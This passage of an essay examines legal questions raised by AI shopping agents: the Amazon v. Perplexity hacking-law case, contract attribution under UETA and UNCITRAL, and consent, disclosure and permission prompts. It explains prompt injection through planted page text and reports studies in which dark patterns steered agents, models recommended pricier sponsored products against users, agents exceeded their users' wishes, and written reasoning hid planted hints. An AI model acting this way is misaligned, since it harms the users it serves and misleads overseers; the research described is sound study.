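Amazon makes a simpler argument to the public: food-delivery apps operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, so shopping agents should too. But a delivery app is a business acting in its own name, as Perplexity was in 2024, so the comparison works less well for software that a customer uses in their own account.

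The Electronic Frontier Foundation, joined by Mozilla and others, argued that Congress wrote the CFAA to deal with break-ins. They said that if it also covered Comet, a company could veto the tools people use to read its website, and could use that veto against competitors. This concern applies directly to Amazon, which launched its own AI agents in 2025. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute argued in their brief, summarised in the Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), that Amazon's reading would also discourage journalism and research in the public interest.

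These are good reasons not to use criminal law to enforce a website owner's refusal, but weaker reasons to deny owners any power to refuse. The Foundation stressed that anyone can see most of Amazon's pages without logging in, but Judge Chesney's order rested on what Comet did inside password-protected accounts. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, thinks that website owners need a right to exclude others to fend off attacks, and that they will also claim a broader right than they should.

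### Instructions planted in a page

In August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted by MLex (2026), that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the rogue actions of agents in their systems. This worry reflects a known weakness in the language models that run agents. A model processes its user's request and the contents of a web page together, with no fully reliable way to tell which words carry the user's authority. This allows prompt injection, in which someone who controls part of a page adds text that the agent may follow as though its user had written it.

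The login session makes the weakness more serious because the agent has the account holder's permissions. If a stranger's text leads it to place an order, the order arrives with a valid cookie and looks like any other. Websites were designed on the assumption that a request with the right cookie came from the customer and that the customer wanted it. Both parts are false when a thief uses a stolen password, but planted text is harder to notice because the request does come from the customer's browser and only the second part is false.

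Researchers had publicly reported such problems in Comet before Amazon sued. Kaba's letter cites an August 2025 article about security audits by Brave, which makes a rival browser, and the security company Guardio. The audits found that Comet left users vulnerable to phishing and malicious instructions. Perplexity responded in court that it had addressed any such risks and that Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce them.

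The panel called Amazon's evidence on this point weak. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping website, and it was not Amazon's. But the judges were deciding whether Amazon faced enough harm to justify an injunction, not whether Comet was safe for its users. Fixing the reported cases also gives only limited reassurance, since nobody can test every text an agent might read.

The panel also did not consider how its main holding would apply to an instruction planted by a stranger. Taken literally, the holding means that the user accesses whatever the Assistant opens, even when the Assistant is following that instruction. The intent requirement would probably protect a user who never wanted the act. A court might also decide that the stranger, rather than the user, used the tool to gain access, but that would be a new application of the statute.

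### An agent on its developer's servers

Suppose a customer gives an agent access to her Amazon account, asks it to reorder coffee when the price drops, and closes her laptop. A week later, the agent buys the coffee through her account, using a browser that runs in the developer's data centre rather than on her computer.

The developer is a corporation, so it can be the "whoever" in the statute. Its own machine now sends requests to Amazon and receives the pages, which fits the panel's definition of access much better than receiving screenshots does. The court would then have to consider authorisation, and *Power Ventures* is a serious problem for the developer because the customer's consent might be enough at first, but probably not after Amazon had told the developer to stop. Ropes & Gray likewise warns that the result may differ if an agent contacts a third party's servers directly.

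The developer could reasonably reply that the customer chose the account and the product and merely borrowed a computer to carry out the order. Goldman cites a copyright case about Cablevision, which offered remote video recording. The court held that the customers who pressed the button made the copies. As a counterexample, he cites a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. As Goldman understands it, the brokers operated the software with RMG's continuing help. He expects courts to examine how much a developer does for its users and, at some still undefined point, to treat the developer as the one acting.

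Whether the user is at the screen is a separate question from where the browser runs. If the coffee agent ran overnight on the customer's own laptop, the data would take the same route as in Comet, and the panel's reasoning would still suggest that the customer was the one acting, even though she was asleep. But the developer's legal position would be weaker than Perplexity's, because Smith noted that the Assistant relied on direction from its user and left open whether a developer might control an agent so closely that the developer itself gains access.

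So the same order from the same account may or may not count as access by the developer, depending on where the browser runs. This distinction has little to do with why Amazon objects, and it gives developers a legal incentive to keep agents on their users' devices. Ropes & Gray tells developers that such designs are less likely to raise problems under the CFAA. But they can be less secure, because the browser on someone's own computer is often logged in to their email and bank.

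### Back to the terms of use

The panel limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" and to the record before it, and stressed that it was not creating a general law of AI agents. It did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

An earlier dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ Labs suggests how much that footnote may matter. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting publicly available data from a website was not access without authorisation under the CFAA. But Ropes & Gray recounts that when the case returned to the lower court, the judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

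Amazon now seems to be moving in the same direction. The Ninth Circuit rejected its latest request on 10 September and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. New evidence about how Comet works could matter a great deal because the panel tied its holding closely to the record. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new filing as relying on contract law rather than hacking law.

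The day before the filing, Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant can use what people share without seeing their passwords. Amazon didn't need a court order to block Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

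That message is addressed to the customer, which follows from the August ruling. If the user is the one accessing the store, the user is also the one who may be breaking its terms. Goldman worries that people could face serious legal exposure because they failed to check whether each website permits their software. Amazon's existing customers at least accepted its terms themselves before they sent an agent. When an agent opens the account and clicks "I agree", a court first has to decide whether anyone accepted the terms.

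## Does a signature or click made by software bind anyone?

For about 25 years, a signature or click made by software has been binding in most of the United States, provided the software was acting for somebody. Around 2000, state legislatures established that two computers could make a contract with nobody watching, and in 2024 a United Nations commission drafted similar rules with AI in mind. Both deliberately removed the assumption of human presence from the making of a contract, but left it in related rules, such as those for undoing a mistake or approving a deal afterwards.

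### What a signature is for

A handwritten signature identifies the signer and shows that they meant to do something with legal consequences. Signing also slows people down a little, which gives them a last chance to reconsider. In *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, Fisher and McCormack (2026) count tedious steps like this as a source of trust in their own right.

Contract law has never required signers to use that last chance, or even to mean what they sign. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man signed a note on the back of a restaurant bill agreeing to sell his farm for $50,000, then later insisted he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have convinced a reasonable buyer that he was serious. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, conclude from such cases that courts have always constructed legal intent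 from outward conduct. If private intent controlled instead, anyone who regretted a bargain could escape it by describing thoughts that nobody can check.

This makes contract law unusually ready for software, which produces outward signs whether or not there is any thought behind them. However, Hoffman points out in *Agentic...Zombies?* that under *Lucy* the buyer must also have really believed the deal was serious.

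### Taking the person out in 1999

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote for states to adopt. The law firm Proskauer reports that every state except New York has done so. Its drafters described a car maker whose computer orders parts when its data fall within preset limits, and a supplier whose computer confirms the order and ships the parts. No employee at either company looks at the order, but the drafters wanted it to be as valid as one on paper.

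The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which follows a model law, allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. It also allows a contract between an electronic agent and a person, for instance when the person clicks a button knowing that this will complete the order.

Section 9 addresses whose contract it is, which section 14 leaves open. An electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the other side may prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. According to the official comment, a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent. E-SIGN, the federal law on electronic signatures that Congress passed in 2000, takes a similar approach. Under E-SIGN, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because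 an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. E-SIGN has no test for attribution, so that question depends on other law.

To sign electronically under UETA, a person must adopt a sound, symbol or process with the intent to sign. The drafters noted that only this intent distinguishes using a cryptographic key to sign a contract from using the same key to gain access to a system. A program has no such intent in the ordinary sense, so the drafters wrote in the comment to section 14 that the intent "flows from the programming and use of the machine". Gervais and Nay similarly locate it in the decision to deploy a system for making transactions.

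This works well in the car maker's case because one company sets the limits and runs the program. But Proskauer points out that a developer programs an AI tool and a customer uses it, and the two may want different things. If the developer has set the tool to favour certain shops, the customer's intention explains the shopping but not the choice of shop.

The drafters foresaw some of this. They described an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own, but thought it conceivable that, within the useful life of the Act, agents would learn from experience and act autonomously. They left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. They also left the terms of an automated contract to ordinary contract law, which raises practical difficulties. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, gives the example of a household agent that buys an equivalent replacement for a product and thereby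 starts a subscription the owner never reviewed. The acceptance might be the owner's instruction weeks earlier or the agent's click. The terms may have changed in between, and it is unclear whether anyone understood them.

### Doing it again in 2024

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it. Its definition of an automated system expressly includes "non-deterministic" systems, which can give different outputs for the same input, so applying it to AI agents doesn't require stretching a definition written in 1999.

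Under article 5 of the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system formed it without human involvement. Article 7 determines whose act an output is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, they follow it. Otherwise, the output is attributed to the person who used the system to produce it. To identify that person, UNCITRAL's *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The user need not have known about the individual steps, and cannot disown an output simply because it was unexpected. Other law decides whether the user must pay for any harm.

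The drafters chose words that would not suggest the system was a party. They avoided "autonomous", which might imply that the system has a will, and "decision", which might imply that it can decide. They also considered a rule for working out what a person intended or knew when a machine had acted for them. One proposal was to look at how the person had designed the system and the circumstances in which they put it into operation. The drafters left the question to judges, because states of mind matter in contract law in too many different ways for one rule to cover.

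UNCITRAL's starting point is that a business using an automated system bears the risk of the system's output. Countries may limit that risk by enacting the optional article 8. It stops the other party from relying on an output that the business could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the business did not expect it.

### A hundred and one packs of dog food

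Proskauer imagines a customer who asks an AI tool for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" brand dog food. The tool orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. If a two-pack costs $30, the bill is $3,030 instead of $30.

Under section 14 of UETA, the order probably formed a contract even though she never saw it. Section 9 probably attributes the order to her, because she sent the tool to shop. Her best hope in the statute is section 10, which lets an individual undo an error made in dealing with another person's electronic agent if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. If she had typed 101 herself on a website with no review page, she could cancel by promptly notifying the shop and taking reasonable steps to return the food, provided she had not used or benefited from any of it. The shop could not remove this right in its terms.

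But her tool made this error by misreading an instruction that would have been clear to a human. The section covers an error "made by the individual", while UETA's rule on attribution uses the broader word "person", which includes companies. That suggests the drafters were thinking of a human who presses the wrong key. She could answer that if the tool's order counts as her act, its mistake should count as hers too. This is a fair argument, but the wording does not plainly support it.

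The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the rule more generously, as letting people avoid an agent's purchases whenever they had no chance to correct an error. This reading is strongest when the agent belongs to the shop, because a customer who makes a mistake while using it is dealing with another person's electronic agent.

Even if the customer wins that argument, she may lose the next one, because most shops display an order summary before the final click. Under the section, the shop's system only has to provide an opportunity to correct the error, even if no person sees it. If her tool clicked straight past the summary, the shop can still use that page as a defence, although it was meant to protect her. Some developers therefore have their agents ask the user to confirm a purchase, which puts a person back at the step where the old rule presupposes one.

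When section 10 does not help, the ordinary law of mistake applies. In the United States, when only the buyer was mistaken, the buyer usually has to show that the seller had reason to know of the mistake or that enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. A warehouse worker might have questioned an order for 101 packs from one household, but a program that accepts any quantity in stock would let it through. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model raises much the same difficulty, since it also depends on what the other party should have known. UNCITRAL's rule on keying errors, in a 2005 convention, covers only natural persons. In practice, many shops would take the food back, but that would depend on their returns policy or goodwill.

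### Asking the programmer

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when software makes a trade. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by software. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off the prices it normally took from other exchanges. B2C2's program then lacked enough data to set a price, so it used one its programmer had entered for such cases, 10 bitcoins for one ether, which was about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's system was automatically closing out some customers' loans and bought ether for them at B2C2's price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

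Quoine argued that a mistake made the trades void. A party who knows that the other side is making a fundamental mistake cannot hold it to the deal, but no human at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened. The majority instead considered what the programmer had known and expected from when he wrote the program until the trades. They found that he had not set the price to exploit someone else's mistake, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

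The majority's method relied on the software being deterministic. The same inputs always produced the same output, so the programmer's choices fixed what the program would do. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, thinks this made *Quoine* a relatively easy case. The developer of an AI agent may never have considered the product, the price or the other party, and the user may have typed only one sentence. Either may well have known nothing about the particular bargain. On the majority's approach, that would favour whoever used the agent, however absurd the price. Mance's approach works better here because it does not require anyone to have had the relevant thought in advance.

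A court might instead examine the agent's own account of why it agreed. Hoffman distinguishes a record of what an agent did, which companies are getting better at keeping, from a record of why it did it, which may not exist in a trustworthy form. He cites Anthropic's 2025 finding that when planted hints changed a model's answer, its written reasoning acknowledged them only about a quarter of the time. If a lawyer later asks the agent why it agreed, it will compose a new answer, and it may give a different one the next day.

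### When an agent exceeds its instructions

In another of Proskauer's examples, a user asks software for running shoes under $100 and it buys a £250 pair from Britain. The result could depend on whether a court treats the software as a tool or like an employee. Someone who uses a tool is generally responsible for what it does, so any dispute over the $100 limit would be between the user and the developer, whose terms of service often disclaim responsibility. An employee who exceeds instructions binds the employer only if the employer gave the other side reason to believe the employee had authority, or later accepts the deal.

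In the shoe example, the user probably has a contract under both approaches, because the shop never saw the limit and the order looked normal. The approaches differ more if the shop sees the limit. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that let an agent tell a seller the limits of its authority. A shop that received the $100 limit with a £250 order could hardly claim it believed the agent was allowed to place it. A strict tool rule might still hold the user to the order, which seems wrong and is a good reason for courts to borrow from the law on human agents here.

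Fisher and McCormack go too far when they write that no jurisdiction has an answer to who is liable when an agent acts outside its scope. In a case decided by a Canadian tribunal in 2024, Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, contrary to the airline's policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for itself, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* observes that Quoine had also argued that software was more than a tool, but to attribute the program's knowledge to the person using it. Both arguments failed. The Canadian ruling was about careless misinformation rather than contract, but it suggests that blaming the software will be a poor defence for a business.

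A company can ratify an unauthorised deal, meaning approve it afterwards, either in words or by keeping the benefits once it knows about the deal. McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who heads the American Arbitration Association, and Hoffman, a law professor, examined software agents in a 2026 paper for the association. Hoffman describes one of the paper's scenarios, in which a company's purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. Because of a configuration error, the agent has accepted a clause requiring the company to cover certain of the suppliers' losses. On Monday, staff receive the goods and pay the invoices as usual. Under the standard rule, a principal that knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act ratifies the act, including terms the principal never saw.

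The company would reply that it did not know about the clause. Hoffman expects suppliers to answer that the company chose not to look. That would be persuasive if the company had ignored a warning or never checked its agent's work, but less so just after an unforeseen error. Ratification also assumes that someone learns of a deal and has time to refuse it. No one can review 12,000 contracts before the first lorry arrives, and if software also pays the invoices, it may be hard to identify when the company knowingly accepted anything. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026), which summarises an interview with McCormack and Hoffman, adds that one error repeated across thousands or millions of deals could lead to class actions.

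The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* says that courts and regulators will handle such disputes with doctrines not designed for autonomous agents, and that the results will probably be costly and unpredictable. It recommends that the companies building agentic commerce help shape the legal arrangements first. The association sells dispute resolution, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, is more confident in existing contract law and finds it flexible enough to deal with unexpected outputs without a special regime.

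Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, raises a more basic objection. In an example Hoffman recounts, one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts. Judged by outward signs alone, this is a contract, but Toomey sees no reason to enforce words that have no connection with anyone's intentions. He thinks intentions matter, and that courts look at outward conduct because it is good evidence of them. Hoffman largely agrees with this theory, but replies that real agents act for principals, and that suppliers ship goods in reliance on those agents. If a company could escape a contract by saying that only its agent had agreed, it would have little reason to deploy agents carefully. This seems right for commerce, where somebody chose to use the agent and hopes to profit from it. Toomey's argument is stronger when a user would be held to a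 bizarre term that nobody on either side wanted.

### Signatures that vouch for a human mind

Outside contract law, courts sometimes still require that a person thought about the matter. In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a letter from the tax office offering to settle his debt for about A$839,000, including interest, if he paid by a certain date. He paid on time, but the tax office then said he still owed interest. An official had entered details into a computer system that produced the letter from a template, and the official had not intended to waive the interest.

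Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached a conclusion to waive the interest, so there was no decision for the taxpayer to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented, warning that this idea of a decision would not suit a government that increasingly acts through automated systems.

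The tax office avoided being bound by its letter on much the same ground that failed for Zehmer in *Lucy*, where he argued that he had not meant the note he signed. Parliament gives a discretion to an official who is supposed to exercise it, which is a reason for caution about public power. But the majority's rule places the risk of a letter the official did not read on the recipient, who had no way of knowing how it was produced. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the official's own decision.

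American foreclosures show that people may sign documents without checking them when an institution requires only the signature. In many states a lender must go to court to take a home, and usually files an affidavit in which an employee swears from knowledge of the records that the borrower owes the money. After the housing crash, lenders needed huge numbers of these affidavits. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed up to 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without checking most of the facts in them. At that rate, he would have had about one minute for each in a normal working month. The practice became known as robo-signing.

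In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. Borrowers who had lost their homes and made valid claims received just under $1,500 each.

If Stephan had been signing contracts for his employer, his failure to read them would hardly have mattered, because a company can commit itself to terms nobody has read. An affidavit, however, is only useful if somebody has checked what it says. An AI agent could compare every figure with the lender's records, perhaps more carefully than an employee with a minute per file. But it cannot take an oath or go to prison for perjury, so the lender would still need an employee to sign. That employee would have little reason to read what the agent had already checked.

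## What do disclosure and consent protect when no person reads?

Contract law has long allowed terms to bind customers who never saw them. But consumer, privacy and security rules require a business or program to show people certain facts before they act, such as the full price, how a company will use their data, or which files an application wants to open. A click then serves as evidence that someone saw and understood the notice, though this evidence was weak even when humans made every click.

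### The fine print before agents

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Bakos and his co-authors tested an argument economists use to defend fine print, that a minority of careful readers protects everyone else. A seller usually can't tell which customers compare terms, so if enough do, it has to offer decent terms to everyone. One or two readers in a thousand are far too few to have that effect.

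*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2020) describes an experiment in which 543 students signed up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A quick-join option let them skip the privacy policy, and 74% took it. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a policy that takes about half an hour to read. The terms of service allowed NameDrop to pass data to employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. 93% of the students agreed to the terms, and 98% missed these clauses. Students in a study may be less careful than people with something at stake, but the software shoppers were real customers, and hardly any of them opened the document.

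An agent that clicks "I agree" therefore usually replaces someone who could have read the terms but wouldn't have. That opportunity to read matters legally, because American courts generally enforce online terms if the notice was conspicuous enough for a reasonably prudent user to see, even if the actual user didn't look. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce terms that two websites had announced in tiny grey type. An agent that works from a page's underlying code can read grey type as easily as black. A court could still ask whether a human would have noticed the notice, even though no human was looking at the page.

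### Before a purchase

EU law requires a web shop to label its final button "order with obligation to pay", or something equally clear. Otherwise the order does not bind the customer. The rule is a response to websites that used harmless-looking buttons to lead people into paid subscriptions. When a software agent clicks a correctly labelled button, the click helps the shop show a court that it followed the rule, but it is not evidence of whether the customer knew she was about to pay.

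Disclosure also serves as evidence of what the trader offered, and this use survives when no person reads it. A trader who displays a price of €40 and charges €60 has overcharged, whether a person or software looked at the page, and the customer can prove it later with a record of the page. But if she doesn't see the price herself, she loses the chance to walk away before paying, unless her agent makes good use of the information.

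Several research groups have tested agents, mostly with dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, for example by hiding the option to refuse. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) built imitation shops, streaming services and news sites in which they could switch each dark pattern on or off. They tested six agents and three language models. A single dark pattern succeeded 41% of the time on average.

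*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) reported a worse result across 700 tasks, 100 of them from real websites. Dark patterns steered agents to the outcome the designer wanted in more than 70% of tasks, compared with an average of 31% for people. Larger models and longer reasoning made agents more susceptible, and neither written warnings nor a separate guard model consistently helped. The two studies used different sites and tasks, so they don't establish a single rate at which such designs steer agents. Both also predate the models people use now, which may do better, but the greater susceptibility of larger models is a reason not to assume so.

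In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues tested agents on 16 types of dark pattern, which are interface designs that trick users. The agents often missed them, and even those that recognised one tended to put finishing the task ahead of avoiding it. Human supervision helped, but supervisors had more to keep track of and tended to fix their attention on part of the screen.

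Ordinary marketing affects agents too. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) set up a mock shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* and randomly varied the products' position, price, ratings and labels. The models they tested penalised products labelled "sponsored" and favoured those endorsed by the platform. Position on the page mattered a lot, but different models preferred different positions. Penalising sponsored products is good judgement, since paid placement is little evidence of quality, but there is no such reason to prefer one corner of the page. If millions of customers use the same model, their agents all share that preference, whereas a seller can't count on human shoppers all having the same bias.

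### Consent to the use of personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. The person must give it by a statement or a clear affirmative action, and a company that relies on consent must be able to show that the person gave it. Consent is one of several legal grounds for using personal data, but many websites depend on it for advertising and tracking.

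The EU's Court of Justice held in *Planet49* (2019) that an online lottery's pre-ticked cookie box did not obtain valid consent, because a user who left the tick in place might never have noticed the box. Requiring users to tick the box themselves was supposed to rule that out. If an agent ticks the box to reach a timetable, its user may never have noticed the box either, so the tick is no better evidence of consent than the lottery's was.

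Even after *Planet49*, a person's click was not reliable evidence of a considered wish. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the most common consent pop-ups on British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. In an accompanying experiment with 40 people, removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, though the participants' views on privacy had presumably not changed.

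Whether an agent's click shows consent depends on what its user told it to do. If a user tells an agent to join a particular shop's mailing list and let the shop use her address for it, the agent conveys a decision she has already made, much as a messenger would. If she only asks for the cheapest train to Lyon and the agent accepts all cookies to clear the screen, the click shows only that a browser selected a button, and a data protection authority would have good reason to give it no weight. The company has to prove consent, but the entry in its website's log is the same in both cases.

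A standing instruction falls between these cases. A user might tell an agent to accept analytics everywhere and refuse advertising. But according to the GDPR's recitals, informed consent requires a person to know at least which company is asking and for what purposes. This user has not heard of most of the websites her agent will visit. The regulation lets a parent consent online on behalf of a young child, but does not mention software doing so for a user.

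Refusal is much easier to delegate than consent, because nobody has to be informed to refuse. The GDPR expressly allows people to object to some uses of their data "by automated means". An agent that rejects every optional request protects its user about as well as a careful human would, so delegation is a problem only when the agent consents.

### Asking permission on the user's own machine

Permission prompts are a security measure rather than a legal one. When a program tries to read the user's contacts or delete a folder, the operating system or the program itself waits for the user to allow it. The designer assumes the user understands the request and has the patience to consider it.

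Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested this assumption in *Android Permissions*, when Android phones still listed every permission before installing an application. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list during installation. In a survey of 308 users, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean.

Coding agents raise the number of prompts, since a single task may involve dozens of commands. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, and gave approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing too many, as a reason for automating some of the decisions. The 93% figure alone does not establish fatigue. If 93% of requests were harmless, a user who checked every one could have the same approval rate as a user who occasionally refused at random. Neither user's overall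 rate would show how often they approved requests they should have refused, which is the more important measure.

Other data suggest that people tire of approving each action and start supervising in another way. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had not simply stopped watching. But an interruption usually comes after the agent has begun to act, when it may already have deleted a folder.

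An approval proves to the developer that someone with access to the keyboard pressed a key, and it may help the developer argue later that the user accepted the risk. If an agent controls the whole screen and clicks "allow" on another program's request, the approval doesn't prove that anyone pressed a key. The prompt was meant to get a decision from someone other than the software, but in this case software made the decision.

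Automated screening is an alternative, but it also makes errors. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, a model that checks each action before it runs, wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. There is no comparable figure for tired humans, so it is unclear whether the classifier does better. A sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files and network addresses, relies less on anyone's judgement in the moment. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its internal use. People may also pay more attention to each prompt when there are fewer, but the 84% figure does not measure this.

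### An agent that reads everything

Agents could well make disclosure work for the first time. McDonald and Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an American would need about 201 hours a year, or 33 minutes a day, to read the policy of every website they visited. A language model can read NameDrop's policy in seconds, and one that knew its user's wishes would presumably have objected to the clause about the first-born child. It could also compare the cancellation terms of six suppliers, which almost nobody does by hand.

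If enough customers used such agents, the economists' careful minority might finally exist, and sellers would have a reason to improve their terms for everyone. This works only if sellers can't tell who reads the terms. A shop that recognises agents could show them better terms than it shows people, and then only customers with agents would benefit. Reading also helps only if the customer can find better terms elsewhere. An agent that finds the same arbitration clause in all six contracts can tell the customer about the clause but can't remove it.

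Attempts to let software handle privacy choices go back more than twenty years, and the early ones failed. Under a standard called P3P, websites published their privacy practices in a form browsers could read, and Internet Explorer used it to decide which cookies to block. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) checked 33,139 websites and found errors in the P3P codes of 11,176, about a third. Reading the codes did not help when they were wrong. Do Not Track, a later signal that let users ask websites not to track them, failed because websites were free to ignore it.

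Do Not Track's successor, Global Privacy Control, differs little from it technically but works better because a regulator can penalise companies that ignore it. The browser attaches a short signal to its requests, and businesses covered by California's privacy act must treat this as an instruction not to sell or share the user's data. The user sets it once and need not read anything afterwards. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California's attorney general accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things.

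The precedent covers only part of what a shopping agent does. The signal can only express a refusal, and it means the same thing on every website. A shopping agent has to agree to purchases, weigh price against delivery time, and notice when a free trial becomes a subscription. The interests of the agent's provider also matter more than they do with the signal. Even for the simple signal, Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, had not built the setting into Chrome by October 2025, when California passed a law requiring browsers to offer one from 2027.

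A shopping agent gives its provider many more opportunities to earn money from the seller. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave language models instructions that set the company's revenue against the user's interest. Most of the models sided with the company in at least some of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. The results show that an ordinary instruction is enough to make an agent serve someone other than its user, even if the agent can read all the terms. They are not evidence that any company gives such instructions, because the researchers wrote the ones in the study. A user who delegates the comparison would have difficulty noticing the problem, because she never sees the cheaper product.

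### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation proposed on 11 November, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and the 27 national regimes that implement it. The Commission concedes in its explanatory memorandum that the old framework predates the attention economy, personalisation and in-app purchases. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, had pressed for the act to also cover AI agents. *Paper Calls for Digital Fairness Act to Regulate Agentic AI* (Tamim, 2025) summarises his argument that consumer law has to work when machines carry out the transaction.

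Articles 26 and 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would cover software that can decide and act with legal effect without human intervention, according to Dolejš's report for the Czech trade press, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. This definition is separate from the one in the EU's AI Act, and the law firm Bristows thinks it may include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. A tool is still covered even if the user approves every purchase.

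A trader that offers such a system to consumers would have to let them choose how far it may act alone. At first use the consumer must actively pick one of three settings:

- confirm every contract the agent proposes;
- confirm only some contracts, according to the consumer's own criteria, such as a maximum price;
- confirm nothing, so that the agent concludes contracts alone.

The trader would have to confirm the choice in a lasting form, such as an email, and the consumer could change it at any time. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to give the basic facts, including the price and the seller's identity. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants contest disputed payments, adds that consumers would keep their rights even on the third setting. Financial services fall outside Article 26, and national law would still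 decide whether a contract is valid.

This moves consent from the individual purchase to the choice of setting. That is sensible, since people may think once about a spending limit but will not think separately about each of forty groceries. That one choice then governs many purchases, and the cookie experiment suggests that the design of the screen will influence it. Merchants can also use the choice as evidence against the person who made it. Chargeflow tells them that a record of the setting will help them answer customers who say they never authorised an order.

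Under the proposal, a provider that is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the merchant, must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whichever setting applies. Busch, whom Dolejš cites, considers the agent provisions the proposal's most innovative part and sees the duty to inform as a way to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents".

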